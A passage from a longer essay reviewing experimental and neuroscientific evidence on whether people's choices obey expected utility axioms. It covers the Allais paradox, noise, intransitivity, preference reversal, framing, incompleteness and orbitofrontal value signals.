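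In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". It tends to appear when the prizes are large and imaginary, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the experimenter states plain probabilities. In a draft that covered 83 experiments and 9,152 pairs of answers, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimated that stating plain probabilities, rather than frequencies or gambles in stages, raises the chance of the Allais pattern by about 13 percentage points.

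The pattern can reverse. In Allais's first problem, moving from A to B shifts ten times as much probability to the top prize as to nothing. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues split the probability more evenly and offered real prizes of up to about $35. In one of their versions, 3% of 155 students made the Allais choices and 56% made the opposite ones. Both patterns violate independence, but the reversal counts against the idea that people are simply drawn to certainty.

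Because large prizes are expensive, experimenters had nearly always used imaginary ones, and it was unclear whether people would behave differently if the money were real. Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 955 students in Nairobi. The small prizes were 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings, and the large prizes were a hundred times as much. The top prize, about $400, was four to five months' income for a typical participant. Participants playing for real money made only one of the two choices, so that neither choice could affect the other.

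| Prizes | Chose A over B | Chose C over D | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, real | 14.8% | 5.1% | 9.8 |
| Large, real | 56.0% | 31.8% | 24.1 |
| Small, imaginary | 27.5% | 10.6% | 16.9 |
| Large, imaginary | 47.8% | 17.0% | 30.8 |

If everyone maximised expected utility without error, the gap would be zero, because anyone who chooses A over B would also choose C over D. With real money, the gap more than doubled when the stakes rose, contrary to economists' frequent suggestion that people would obey the theory if enough depended on it. The experiment also suggests that hypothetical choices over large sums predict real choices over large sums better than real choices over small sums do.

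### Inconsistency by accident

People often answer the same question differently when asked again. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students in Zurich each choice between gambles 11 times. The students gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases on the Allais-type choices. So someone who shows the Allais pattern once may have done so by chance.

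Economists represent this with random utility models, in which each choice follows a ranking but the utilities behind the ranking vary at random from one choice to the next. In a common version, each gamble has a fixed expected utility plus a random error drawn anew for each choice, so mistakes are more frequent when two gambles are close in value.

This kind of noise can produce the common ratio pattern in someone whose underlying preferences obey independence. Suppose she prefers the certain 3,000 and chooses it 80% of the time. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, but the errors stay the same size. If the errors follow a bell curve, she now chooses the safer gamble only about 58% of the time. If she faces each problem once, she makes the Allais choices 33% of the time and the opposite ones 12% of the time. An experimenter who didn't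 allow for noise would think she systematically preferred certainty.

To get around this problem, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) asked people to value gambles instead of choosing between them. For example, participants might give the certain sum they consider as good as an 80% chance of $30, and then the sum that, at a 25% chance, they consider as good as a 20% chance of $30. Independence implies that the two sums are equal. The study found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference among 900 online participants.

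Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that noise can bias valuations too, and that under some common assumptions almost any pair of average valuations is compatible with expected utility theory. They prefer a stricter test on choices. Noise of the kind described above pulls a person's choices towards 50%, but not past it. So she violates independence if she chooses the safe option more than half the time in one problem and less than half in the other. In Kahneman and Tversky's group, the share choosing the safe option fell from 80% to 35%. A companion meta-study, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann's *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (2022), covers 143 designs and 14,909 observations. In 41% of these designs the majority switched in the direction Allais predicted, and in 7% it switched the other way.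 In the experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues, both figures were 10%.

However, the majority test is less conclusive for a group than for one person. Suppose two-thirds of a group prefer the safe option in both problems, but choose it reliably in the first and choose at random in the second. The rest always choose the risky option. The share choosing the safe option then falls from 67% to 33%, although nobody's underlying preference violates independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge such cases but think allowing for this much noise makes expected utility theory almost impossible to reject. They simulated choices by people who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's rival account, in which people give distorted weights to probabilities. In 10,000 simulations, the lenient test detected the departure from expected utility 3 times and the majority test 9,727 times.

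Repeated choices by the same person are better evidence. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues combined them with response times, because people decide faster when one option seems clearly better. For each student and pair of gambles, they counted how many times the student had chosen each gamble within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If one gamble's count was never lower than the other's, then any model in a wide class that reproduces the student's choices and response times must give that gamble at least as high a utility. The method doesn't require a particular distribution of errors, but it assumes that errors average zero and that choices between gambles closer in utility take longer. It identified a preference in 89% of cases.

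In the three common ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of students preferred the risky option when the alternative was certain, and between 52% and 65% preferred it once the probabilities were scaled down. Noise can't plausibly explain so large a change. The effect was smaller in problems like Allais's first one. The share preferring the risky option rose from 37% to 52% in one version and from 34% to 53% in another, but didn't change significantly in a third.

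Many people's preferences therefore violate independence, but how often they do depends heavily on the gambles. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), a later draft by McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, the critics of the choice experiments, measures both kinds of effect over a wider range of gambles. It finds regularities that neither expected utility theory nor its leading alternatives explain.

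### Preferences that seem to go in circles

Tversky's 1969 experiment is the best-known one on transitivity. He used five gambles, starting with a 7/24 chance of $5.00. In each later gamble, the prize was 25 cents smaller and the chance of winning 1/24 higher, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a circle, without numbers, which made neighbouring gambles look almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose the larger prize when the chances looked alike, but the better chance when the difference was obvious. They would then prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

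Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern, so his results don't show how common it is. Each of the eight chose between every pair 20 times, and most of them showed the expected cycle in their majority choices. Tversky's standard was weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, also chooses X over Z at least half the time.

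This standard can fail even if every choice follows a transitive ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, give a pattern of choice frequencies that shows this. We can produce it with someone whose taste in drinks varies over ten days:

| Her ranking that day | Days | Tea or coffee? | Coffee or juice? | Tea or juice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, coffee, juice | 4 | Tea | Coffee | Tea |
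| Coffee, juice, tea | 2 | Coffee | Coffee | Juice |
| Juice, tea, coffee | 2 | Tea | Juice | Juice |
| Juice, coffee, tea | 2 | Coffee | Juice | Juice |
| **Majority choice** | **10** | **Tea, 6 days** | **Coffee, 6 days** | **Juice, 6 days** |

A person whose ranking of drinks changes from day to day may usually choose tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, even though her preferences are not circular on any single day.

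A mixture of transitive rankings can't produce every pattern of choices. If P(X,Y) is the probability of choosing X over Y, then under any such mixture P(X,Y) + P(Y,Z) − P(X,Z) is at most 1 for any three options. In the example, it is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. If someone made each choice in the cycle 90% of the time, the value would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so no mixture would fit.

In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used limits of this kind to test 18 people on an updated version of Tversky's gambles and other sets of gambles. They found that mixtures of transitive rankings fitted nearly all the data. The test was demanding, because with five gambles only about one in twenty possible combinations of choice frequencies would pass. They also reexamined Tversky's data and more than twenty other studies, and found that many of the supposed cycles were consistent with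 transitive preferences.

Their result shows that the evidence against transitivity was weaker than it had seemed, but it does not rule out circular preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that in separate work their response-time method did reveal some intransitive preferences between gambles. Under the mixture model, the tea drinker has a transitive ranking every day, but no single ranking explains her choices over the ten days, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer her lasting preferences from those choices.

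Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition. It requires that if someone chooses X over Y and Y over Z at least half the time, the probability that she chooses X over Z is at least as high as the higher of the other two probabilities. This holds in models with fixed utilities where the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in utility. One of these is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), and a higher β means fewer mistakes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most common model of noisy choice in research on AI systems that learn what people want.

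The person with job offers in Oslo and Lisbon shows how strong transitivity can fail. She always picks the Oslo job with a £500 raise over the original Oslo job, and she picks Lisbon over the original Oslo job about half the time. Strong transitivity would then require her to always pick Oslo with the raise over Lisbon. More plausibly, she would still pick Lisbon nearly half the time. This counts against models with fixed utilities and the same noise in every comparison, but not against transitive preferences.

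### Choosing and pricing

Preference reversal is harder to explain by noise. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared people's choices between two bets with the prices they put on them. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a small chance of a large one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used this pair in 1979:

- The safe bet wins $4 with probability 35/36 and loses $1 otherwise.
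- The long shot wins $16 with probability 11/36 and loses $1.50 otherwise.

Suppose people are offered two bets, a safe one that will probably win a small amount and a long shot that could win much more, each worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet but would demand more money to give up the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, published in 1971, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs and later priced each bet separately. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 73% of the students put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet, was much rarer.

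Grether and Plott set out to discredit this finding as it applied to economics. They suspected that students with nothing to gain weren't taking the task seriously, so they paid some participants according to their answers. Payment made the reversals more common. When paid participants chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot about 70% of the time, compared with 56% for unpaid participants. When paid participants chose the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only about 13% of the time. To Grether and Plott, the result seemed to threaten the idea that people optimise anything at all, even in simple choices.

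The answers imply a cycle if choosing and pricing measure the same preference, an assumption known as procedure invariance. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7. Under this assumption, she values the long shot the same as $7, prefers $7 to $4, and values $4 the same as the safe bet, yet she prefers the safe bet to the long shot.

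Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations in 1990 by offering people a sum of money between their two prices. Someone who really values the long shot at $7 should choose it over $5. If she takes the $5, her price was too high. The researchers attributed only about 10% of reversals to circular preferences, and about two-thirds to overpricing of the long shot alone. They argued that when people have to answer in dollars, they pay more attention to the dollar amounts in the bets and less to the chances of winning.

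Some economists have suggested that people who show these reversals may still have a stable ranking of the bets. Grether and Plott's method of rewarding honest prices works only if people obey independence, so someone with stable preferences of the Allais kind might state misleading prices. This could explain some of the reversals in experiments where prices affected payment, but not those in experiments where they didn't. Since the same person can rank two bets differently when she chooses between them and when she prices them, the explanation needs to include how she was asked.

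The same difficulty arises in the Allais debate. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues argue that, because choosing differs from pricing, errors in valuations may not be as well behaved as some tests assume. Finding no common ratio pattern in people's valuations therefore doesn't show that there is none in their choices.

### The disease problem

Framing experiments describe the same choice in different ways. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 people chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option.

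Saving 200 of 600 people means 400 die, so the two groups faced the same choice. The experiment tests description invariance, the assumption that people rank the same options the same way however we describe them. Description invariance isn't one of the four axioms, but the axioms presuppose it because they concern rankings of options, not of descriptions.

One objection is that the descriptions aren't quite equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. David Mandel found in 2014 that adding the word "exactly" removed the effect. In 2016, however, Christina Chick and colleagues still found the effect after making the wording unambiguous. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the original result, but probably not all of it.

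The framing effect has replicated well, though usually at a smaller size. Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered 136 papers with nearly 30,000 participants and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations across many kinds of problem. For the disease problem, the Many Labs project of 2014 tested more than 6,000 people at 36 sites and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with about 1.1 in the original experiment. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems, including the Allais-type ones, with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The original results held for 94% of the items, often with smaller effects.

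### People who would rather not choose

All the experiments so far require an answer, so they can't distinguish someone who has a preference from someone who picks because she must. A test of completeness has to give participants a way not to choose.

Some of these tests use bets with unknown odds, which Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the reverse, so the problem concerns their beliefs more than their preferences.

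In 2019 Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl had people choose between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, or leave the decision to a random device. If someone used the device because she was indifferent between the bets, a small improvement in the known odds should make her choose that bet. A substantial share of participants kept using the device over a range of different odds, which indifference doesn't explain. They may have been unable to compare the bets, or they may have liked leaving the choice to chance, and their use of the device alone doesn't show which.

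In a 2023 paper, Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let participants say that they couldn't rank two gambles. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, they estimated each person's preferences from her rankings and based her payment on the estimate. About 40% of participants reported some incompleteness in their preferences, though each did so for only a few comparisons. Incompleteness was about as common when the odds were known, which suggests that the difficulty came from people's tastes rather than their beliefs. When participants had to choose, their answers became more inconsistent. On a looser measure that also counts inconsistencies as signs of incompleteness, up to 98% of participants showed some, but some of those inconsistencies may be mistakes.

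This evidence is limited to gambles for modest sums, where the options differ only in money and odds. We might expect people to rank such gambles easily. If many people can't always do so, it would be surprising if everyone could rank careers, or compare literacy with longer lives.

### Constructed preferences

Many psychologists conclude from these results that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, so those preferences depend on how the question is put. On this view, someone who prices a bet works out a value from whatever the question makes prominent, rather than recalling one she already has. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold a related view, that people build their preferences from more basic reasons and values.

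Preference reversal and framing support this conclusion because in both, people's ranking of the same options changes. If someone had one stable ranking and reported it accurately, her answers would not depend on the wording of the question or the method of asking.

The Allais choices alone don't show that people lack stable preferences. Someone could make them while having a complete, transitive and unchanging ranking of every gamble, and economists have developed several theories that describe such rankings. She would violate only the independence axiom, and we could still learn her preferences and predict her choices from them. However, the Allais pattern can also vary with presentation. In Conlisk's experiments, the share of students making the Allais choices fell from 44% to 11% when he presented the same gambles in stages. Any stable ranking of overall probabilities, whether or not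 it obeys independence, would have produced the same choices in both versions, so the drop casts doubt on stable rankings too.

A defender of stable preferences can reply that people have them but report them badly. Perhaps each person has one true value for the long shot, and pricing inflates it. This reply works best if there is an independent reason to trust one method over the other. For bets, there is some reason to trust choices, since Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found that pricing caused most of the reversals. In the disease problem, it is much less clear which wording would reveal what people really want, and no further fact about saving 200 people seems to settle it.

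The results also don't show that people construct all their preferences from nothing. If the two groups in the disease problem were alike, at least half of the people would have switched programmes under the other wording, but up to half would have chosen the same one. Nearly everyone would rather save 400 people than 200, however the question is worded. People most plausibly construct preferences when they have to trade off things they find hard to compare, such as a certain rescue against the chance of a larger one. Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that forced choices are less consistent fits this, because someone who has to choose between two options without a settled ranking of them may decide based on how the question is worded.

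Osmani sorts the findings of behavioural economics by how much they challenge rational choice theory, and he thinks many of them challenge it very little. People misjudge probabilities because they rely on rules of thumb, such as judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. He considers this a sensible way to save effort that leaves the theory intact. He takes a similar view of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss about twice as much as an equal gain. Economists can account for it by measuring utility from a reference point, such as a person's current wealth, while still assuming that the person maximises something.

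Other findings require economists to reformulate their models. Osmani puts menu dependence and framing in this group and treats them alike. His example of framing is that employees save more in a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out than if they have to sign up. He suggests that the default gives them information about what sensible people do, so they can have good reason to respond to it. Fairness might require a more radical change. If people treat others fairly out of what Sen called commitment, economists would have to give up the assumption that people pursue only their own goals.

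Osmani doesn't include the Allais pattern among his types, but it fits best with those that require reformulation, since economists can drop independence and keep a ranking for people to maximise. His treatment of framing works well for pensions and less well for the disease problem, where both descriptions give the same numbers and neither comes with a recommendation. His remedy is to include the process of choice in the description of the outcome, so that saving 200 people under one wording could count as a different outcome from letting 400 die under the other. That would restore consistency, but few people who noticed that the two descriptions were equivalent would think the difference mattered. It is also hard to see how this remedy could help with preference reversal, because if the long shot is one object when someone prices it and another when she chooses it, we can't infer from her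 price what she would choose.

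## Evidence from neuroscience and whether it bears on preference

Someone who turns down a bet and then puts a high price on it may have a fixed value for the bet and report it inaccurately, or she may work out a new value each time. We can't tell which from her answers alone. Since the late 1990s, researchers in neuroeconomics have looked for such values in the brain. Many start from the hypothesis that the brain gives every option a value on one scale and selects the option with the highest value. They call the scale a common currency because it has to cover food, money, effort and anything else a person might trade off.

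If the hypothesis is true, utility could be a real quantity that helps cause choices. If it is false, people might still choose as if they had utilities, which is all that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires.

### Neurons that track value

In 2006 the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported that the activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, followed the value of what monkeys could choose. WashU Medicine describes this as the first concrete evidence for an idea that goes back to Bernoulli. The monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts, and the researchers inferred the relative value of the juices from these choices, according to the laboratory's page at Washington University in St. Louis. If a monkey is as likely to choose one drop of grape juice as three drops of apple juice, then one drop of grape is worth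 three of apple to the monkey, and two drops of grape are worth six of apple.

The researchers found three groups of cells. Offer value cells followed the value of one of the juices on offer. Chosen value cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey took, so they would respond alike to two drops of grape juice and six of apple if the monkey valued them equally. Chosen juice cells responded to which juice it took, whatever the amount. These responses didn't depend on which side each juice was on or how the monkey moved, so the cells weren't just preparing a movement.

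*Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (Harvard Gazette, 2007) described a follow-up study in which some cells responded to an option the same way whatever the alternative was. Padoa-Schioppa linked this to transitivity. If each option has the same value on every menu, and a monkey always takes the option with the higher value, its choices can't form a cycle. But the monkeys were choosing between guaranteed amounts of juice, so their choices don't test independence, which concerns gambles.

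A cell can also track value without helping to cause the choice. Padoa-Schioppa's group tested this in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) by applying weak electrical stimulation to the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. The stimulation disrupted the comparison between juices but did not change the values of the offers.

Results in rodents conflict. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues switched off the medial orbitofrontal cortex in rats, having earlier switched off the lateral part, and neither procedure changed the rats' choices. Switching off the medial part did change the same rats' behaviour in a task where each reward took more work than the last, so the procedure had evidently worked. By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues found in *Neural mechanisms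 of economic choices in mice* (2020) that switching off the lateral orbital area made mice's choices more variable and the relative values of the juices shift erratically. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues, in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023), found that rats' choices depended on part of the orbitofrontal cortex and on a connected area deeper in the brain, the dorsomedial striatum. Miller, Botvinick and Brody reached a different conclusion, which they state in their title, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. The experiments used different species, tasks and parts of the cortex, which may explain some of the disagreement.

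### Values that change with the alternatives

Other recordings suggest that the brain values options relative to each other. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse.

Value signals may depend on the menu because a neuron can fire only so fast. If it used the same scale for offers of up to two drops of juice and offers of up to ten, its firing rate would hardly distinguish the small ones. Offer value cells, which encode the value of one of the juices on offer, avoid this by rescaling, so that when the range of offers doubles, each extra drop changes the firing rate by half as much. A decision based directly on these firing rates would be biased against whichever juice came in the wider range, but *Optimal coding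 and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range doesn't change monkeys' preferences. Some later step in the decision must therefore correct for the rescaling, which means that menu-dependent value signals don't necessarily make choices depend on the menu.

Kenway Louie, Paul Glimcher and colleagues proposed a different kind of rescaling, called divisive normalisation. As *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making* summarises it, the brain divides the value of each option by a weighted sum of the values of the options present. In the simplest version, where all the weights are equal, two options worth 10 and 8 would have these coded values:

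| Option | Value | Coded value if the third option is worth 2 | Coded value if the third option is worth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second best | 8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Third | 2 or 7 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The best option keeps the highest coded value, so the ranking doesn't change. But a better third option reduces the gap between the other two from 0.10 to 0.08. If the amount of noise in the brain stays the same, the chooser will mistake the second-best option for the best more often. This would violate a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, on which a third option should make no difference to the choice between the other two. (It is separate from the independence axiom.)

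The evidence for this rule is mixed. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports signals of the kind the rule predicts, and *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior* finds that monkeys' choices adapt to recent rewards roughly as a version of the rule predicts. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reports that, in several experiments, a better third option made people choose less accurately between the other two. But the paper on intraparietal stimulation reports little consensus even on whether a third option makes choices better or worse. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* (2023) finds that divisive normalisation poorly describes the values people learn from rewards.

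In a 2025 study, *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative in human value-learning*, people learned the values of three options and then estimated them. Across two experiments with 98 participants, people gave lower estimates for the two better options when the third was more valuable. The effect was about 0.7 standard deviations for the best option and 0.4 for the second best. The third option had therefore already affected how people valued the other two before they had to choose between them.

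### Choices after brain damage

Recordings from healthy brains can't show whether a person needs a given area to choose consistently, so researchers studied patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain where scans often find signals that vary with value. Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011), in *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, gave patients a test from experimental economics that resembles the tests of shoppers' purchases. The patients' choices between real foods violated the revealed preference conditions more often than other people's did, and no utility function can account for choices that violate those conditions.

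A patient could fail this test because she has circular preferences or because her preferences vary from one choice to the next. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) distinguished these explanations using a method Dana had helped develop for Tversky's gambles. Participants chose between artworks, chocolate bars or gambles, facing all ten pairs of five items in each category 15 times. The researchers then tested whether any mixture of transitive rankings could explain how often participants chose each item. Participants also chose once between every pair in a larger set, so that the researchers could count cycles as earlier studies had.

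| Group | People | Tests showing a significant violation | Cycles in single choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 13 | 0 of 39 | 9.9% |
| Other frontal damage | 10 | 1 of 30 | 9.1% |
| No damage | 20 | 5 of 60 | 5.7% |

The patients with ventromedial damage made more cyclical choices than healthy people, as in the earlier studies, but none significantly violated the test of transitivity. Their decisions were also noisier than those of either other group, according to a model fitted to choices and response times. Yu and colleagues conclude that people need this region for stable preferences but not for transitive ones.

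Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass the test, but the patients weren't choosing at random. One of the four who made the most cycles picked a favourite artwork over each of the others at least 93% of the time. The groups are small, though, and the cycles were about as common after damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a 2023 review of such studies, describes the inconsistency after ventromedial damage as small and not always present.

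Some patients come closer to the theory than healthy people do. *Behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia patients do not succumb to the Allais paradox* (2014) studied patients with a dementia that damages the frontal lobes, and suggests that they may fail to anticipate regret. These patients also took more risks in another task. In *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (2021), a patient with damage on both sides of the brain did unusually well at a gambling task because he was less subject to common biases. PsyPost reports that the study also included 16 patients with other medial frontal damage and 33 healthy people, but the most striking result comes from this one patient. People can evidently obey an axiom in an experiment and still decide badly elsewhere.

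### Wanting and liking

Even a clear value signal could reflect more than one thing. The psychologist Kent Berridge argued from experiments on rats that wanting a reward and liking it depend on partly separate brain systems. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food, but they still make the facial movements that normally go with pleasure when an experimenter puts sugar on their tongues.

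People's choices can also diverge from what they enjoy. In *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making following lesions to the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, participants learned to perform actions for food and then ate one of the foods until they were full. Patients with damage to this region kept choosing the action that produced that food, although they rated its pleasantness much as healthy people did.

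Like the polite guest's choice, these patients' choices can mislead an observer about what is good for the person choosing, but for a different reason. Sen explained the guest's choice by commitment or good manners, which would not plausibly explain the patients'. This is an objection to expected utility theory only if utility is supposed to measure pleasure. If utility measures how strongly people want things, as many realists think, a gap between wanting and liking does not count against the theory.

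### The case against a value signal

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not compute values in many choices. They use "value" to mean a single number for each option, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on what else is available. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it usually does.

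Their first reason is that other things rise and fall with value. A better reward attracts more attention, produces more surprise and makes an animal move more vigorously. An experimenter who finds a cell that responds more to better rewards has to rule these out. A cell might also be responding to which option is present rather than to its value. With three juices on offer, a cell that happened to respond most to the best juice and least to the worst would look like a value cell. Other cells would show the reverse pattern by chance, and some cells in the orbitofrontal cortex do respond less as value rises, while most show no relation to it.

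Hayden and Niv use a 2016 experiment by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis to illustrate the problem. Rich and Wallis trained a computer program to tell from a monkey's brain activity which of four amounts of juice was on offer, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml. The program did better than chance, but it may have been distinguishing four different outcomes rather than amounts on a common scale. A better test would offer the monkey two lots of 0.05 ml together. If the brain represents value on a scale, it should respond much as it does to a single offer of 0.10 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test.

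Hayden and Niv also raise a problem that better recordings wouldn't solve. To tell whether a cell tracks value or preference, we need a case where the two differ, but researchers infer value from preference. Hayden and Niv suggest changing people's preferences without changing what the options are worth, for instance by drawing attention to one option. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change when researchers do this, which counts against a signal for economic worth that is separate from preference. But if preferences are real states in the brain, we would expect to find a signal that changes with them.

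If the brain doesn't compare values, it could choose by rules of thumb, such as comparing apartments on price first and on size only if the prices are close. One such rule, the priority heuristic, can produce both the Allais choices and some intransitive ones. The brain could also learn directly what to do. In a machine learning design called actor-critic, one component, the critic, predicts how much reward a situation will bring, and another, the actor, becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than predicted. Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that produce 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After enough practice, the actor's tendencies to perform them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always gets three drops, but these numbers don't record that two drops are better than one, or that the fourth action is as good as the third.

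Hayden and Niv cite a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought losses less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to choose the one that brought losses, which had been the right choice in its own pair. This is hard to explain if they had learned each option's value on a single scale. But they could have learned its value relative to the other option in its pair, so the result doesn't rule out that they learned values.

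The 2022 stimulation experiment rebuts part of this case, because it suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex helps monkeys compare options and doesn't merely reflect the result. It doesn't show that the comparison uses one scale for every kind of good.

### From several brain systems to several rankings

The economist Nuno Martins uses neuroscience against a different assumption, that one complete ranking lies behind all of a person's choices. Sen had argued that people act on conflicting motives, but he hadn't explained where the motives come from. Martins (2010), in *Can neuroscience inform economics?*, looks for the explanation in the work of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. The argument has five steps:

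1. A person's choices depend on several brain systems, including those for fear, for bonding with other people and for planning.
2. These systems produce different motives, and different motives can rank the same options differently.
3. Which systems are active, and how strongly, depends on the situation and on what the person has learned.
4. The same person may therefore rank the same options differently at different times, and may be unable to rank some of them.
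5. So economists can't assume that a single complete ranking describes her choices.

Martins illustrates the second step with a 2006 study by Daria Knoch and colleagues, who found that people rely on an area towards the front right of the brain to override selfish impulses and act fairly. In an earlier draft, *Neuroeconomics, Rationality and Preference Formation* (2007), Martins also applies the argument to menu dependence. If a new item on the menu frightens someone, they may give more weight to safety and rank all the other items differently.

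Some economists already allow for more than one ranking. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, for example, model a person who has one ranking in a "cold", deliberate state and another in a "hot", emotional one. Martins thinks this is still too simple, because brain systems constantly affect each other and nobody can isolate the contribution of each. He concludes that neuroscience can help economists describe the sources of people's motives but will seldom let them predict exactly what people will do.

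The weakest step in the argument is the inference from several brain systems to several preference rankings. Sight and touch are separate systems, yet they usually produce a single judgement about an object's shape. The brain might likewise combine fear, fairness and hunger into one ranking, as proponents of the common currency hypothesis claim it does. Damasio himself proposes that the ventromedial region connects emotions with knowledge of the situation. To show that the systems don't produce a single ranking, we need evidence about how their outputs combine, not just evidence that there are several systems.

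The fourth step also makes two claims that need different evidence. The experiments on transitivity support the claim that rankings vary, since mixtures of rankings fit people's choices well. Conflict between brain systems doesn't by itself show that anyone's ranking is incomplete, because one motive may simply outweigh another. An economist can say that the frightened diner's preferences depend on her state of mind, just as her preference for an umbrella depends on the weather. But the more such states economists allow, the fewer choices the theory rules out. Martins's best-supported conclusion is his cautious one, that a single complete ranking should be established in each case rather than assumed.

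### The case for mindless economics

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005) reject testing economic theory against the brain in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They were responding to a programme that Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2004) had set out in *Neuroeconomics*. Their main argument is that economists aim to predict how choices change with incentives and opportunities, such as prices and incomes. When economists give someone a utility function, they are summarising her choices, not describing what happens in her head. On this view, economic theory implies nothing about the brain, so no discovery about the brain can confirm or contradict it.

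The traveller's utility of 0.75 for Bangkok records her answer about the ticket to Cardiff. If a neuroscientist scanned her brain and found nothing corresponding to 0.75, her answer would be the same, and the number would still predict her other choices.

Harrison and Ross (2010) explain in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics* that, on this position, psychology may inspire economists' hypotheses, but economic models should include only variables that affect what people choose, not those that affect only how they choose. Gul and Pesendorfer present this as a description of what economists do. In their view, the relationships economists study, such as the effect of a tax on spending, don't depend on the details of mental processes.

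Gul and Pesendorfer also argue that standard theory can account for most of the behaviour that psychologists regard as anomalous by attributing it to unusual preferences, mistaken beliefs or limits on what people can do. Their 2001 model of temptation and procrastination is an example. It explains such behaviour with a single self, whereas other economists had explained it as a struggle between several selves inside one person.

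The main argument is sound if expected utility theory is only about choices. It is a complete reply to Hayden and Niv, since a brain without a value signal could still produce choices that obey the axioms, but only a partial reply to Martins. If conflicting brain systems led someone to make choices that no single ranking could explain, those choices would be evidence against the theory, and an economist could observe them without brain imaging.

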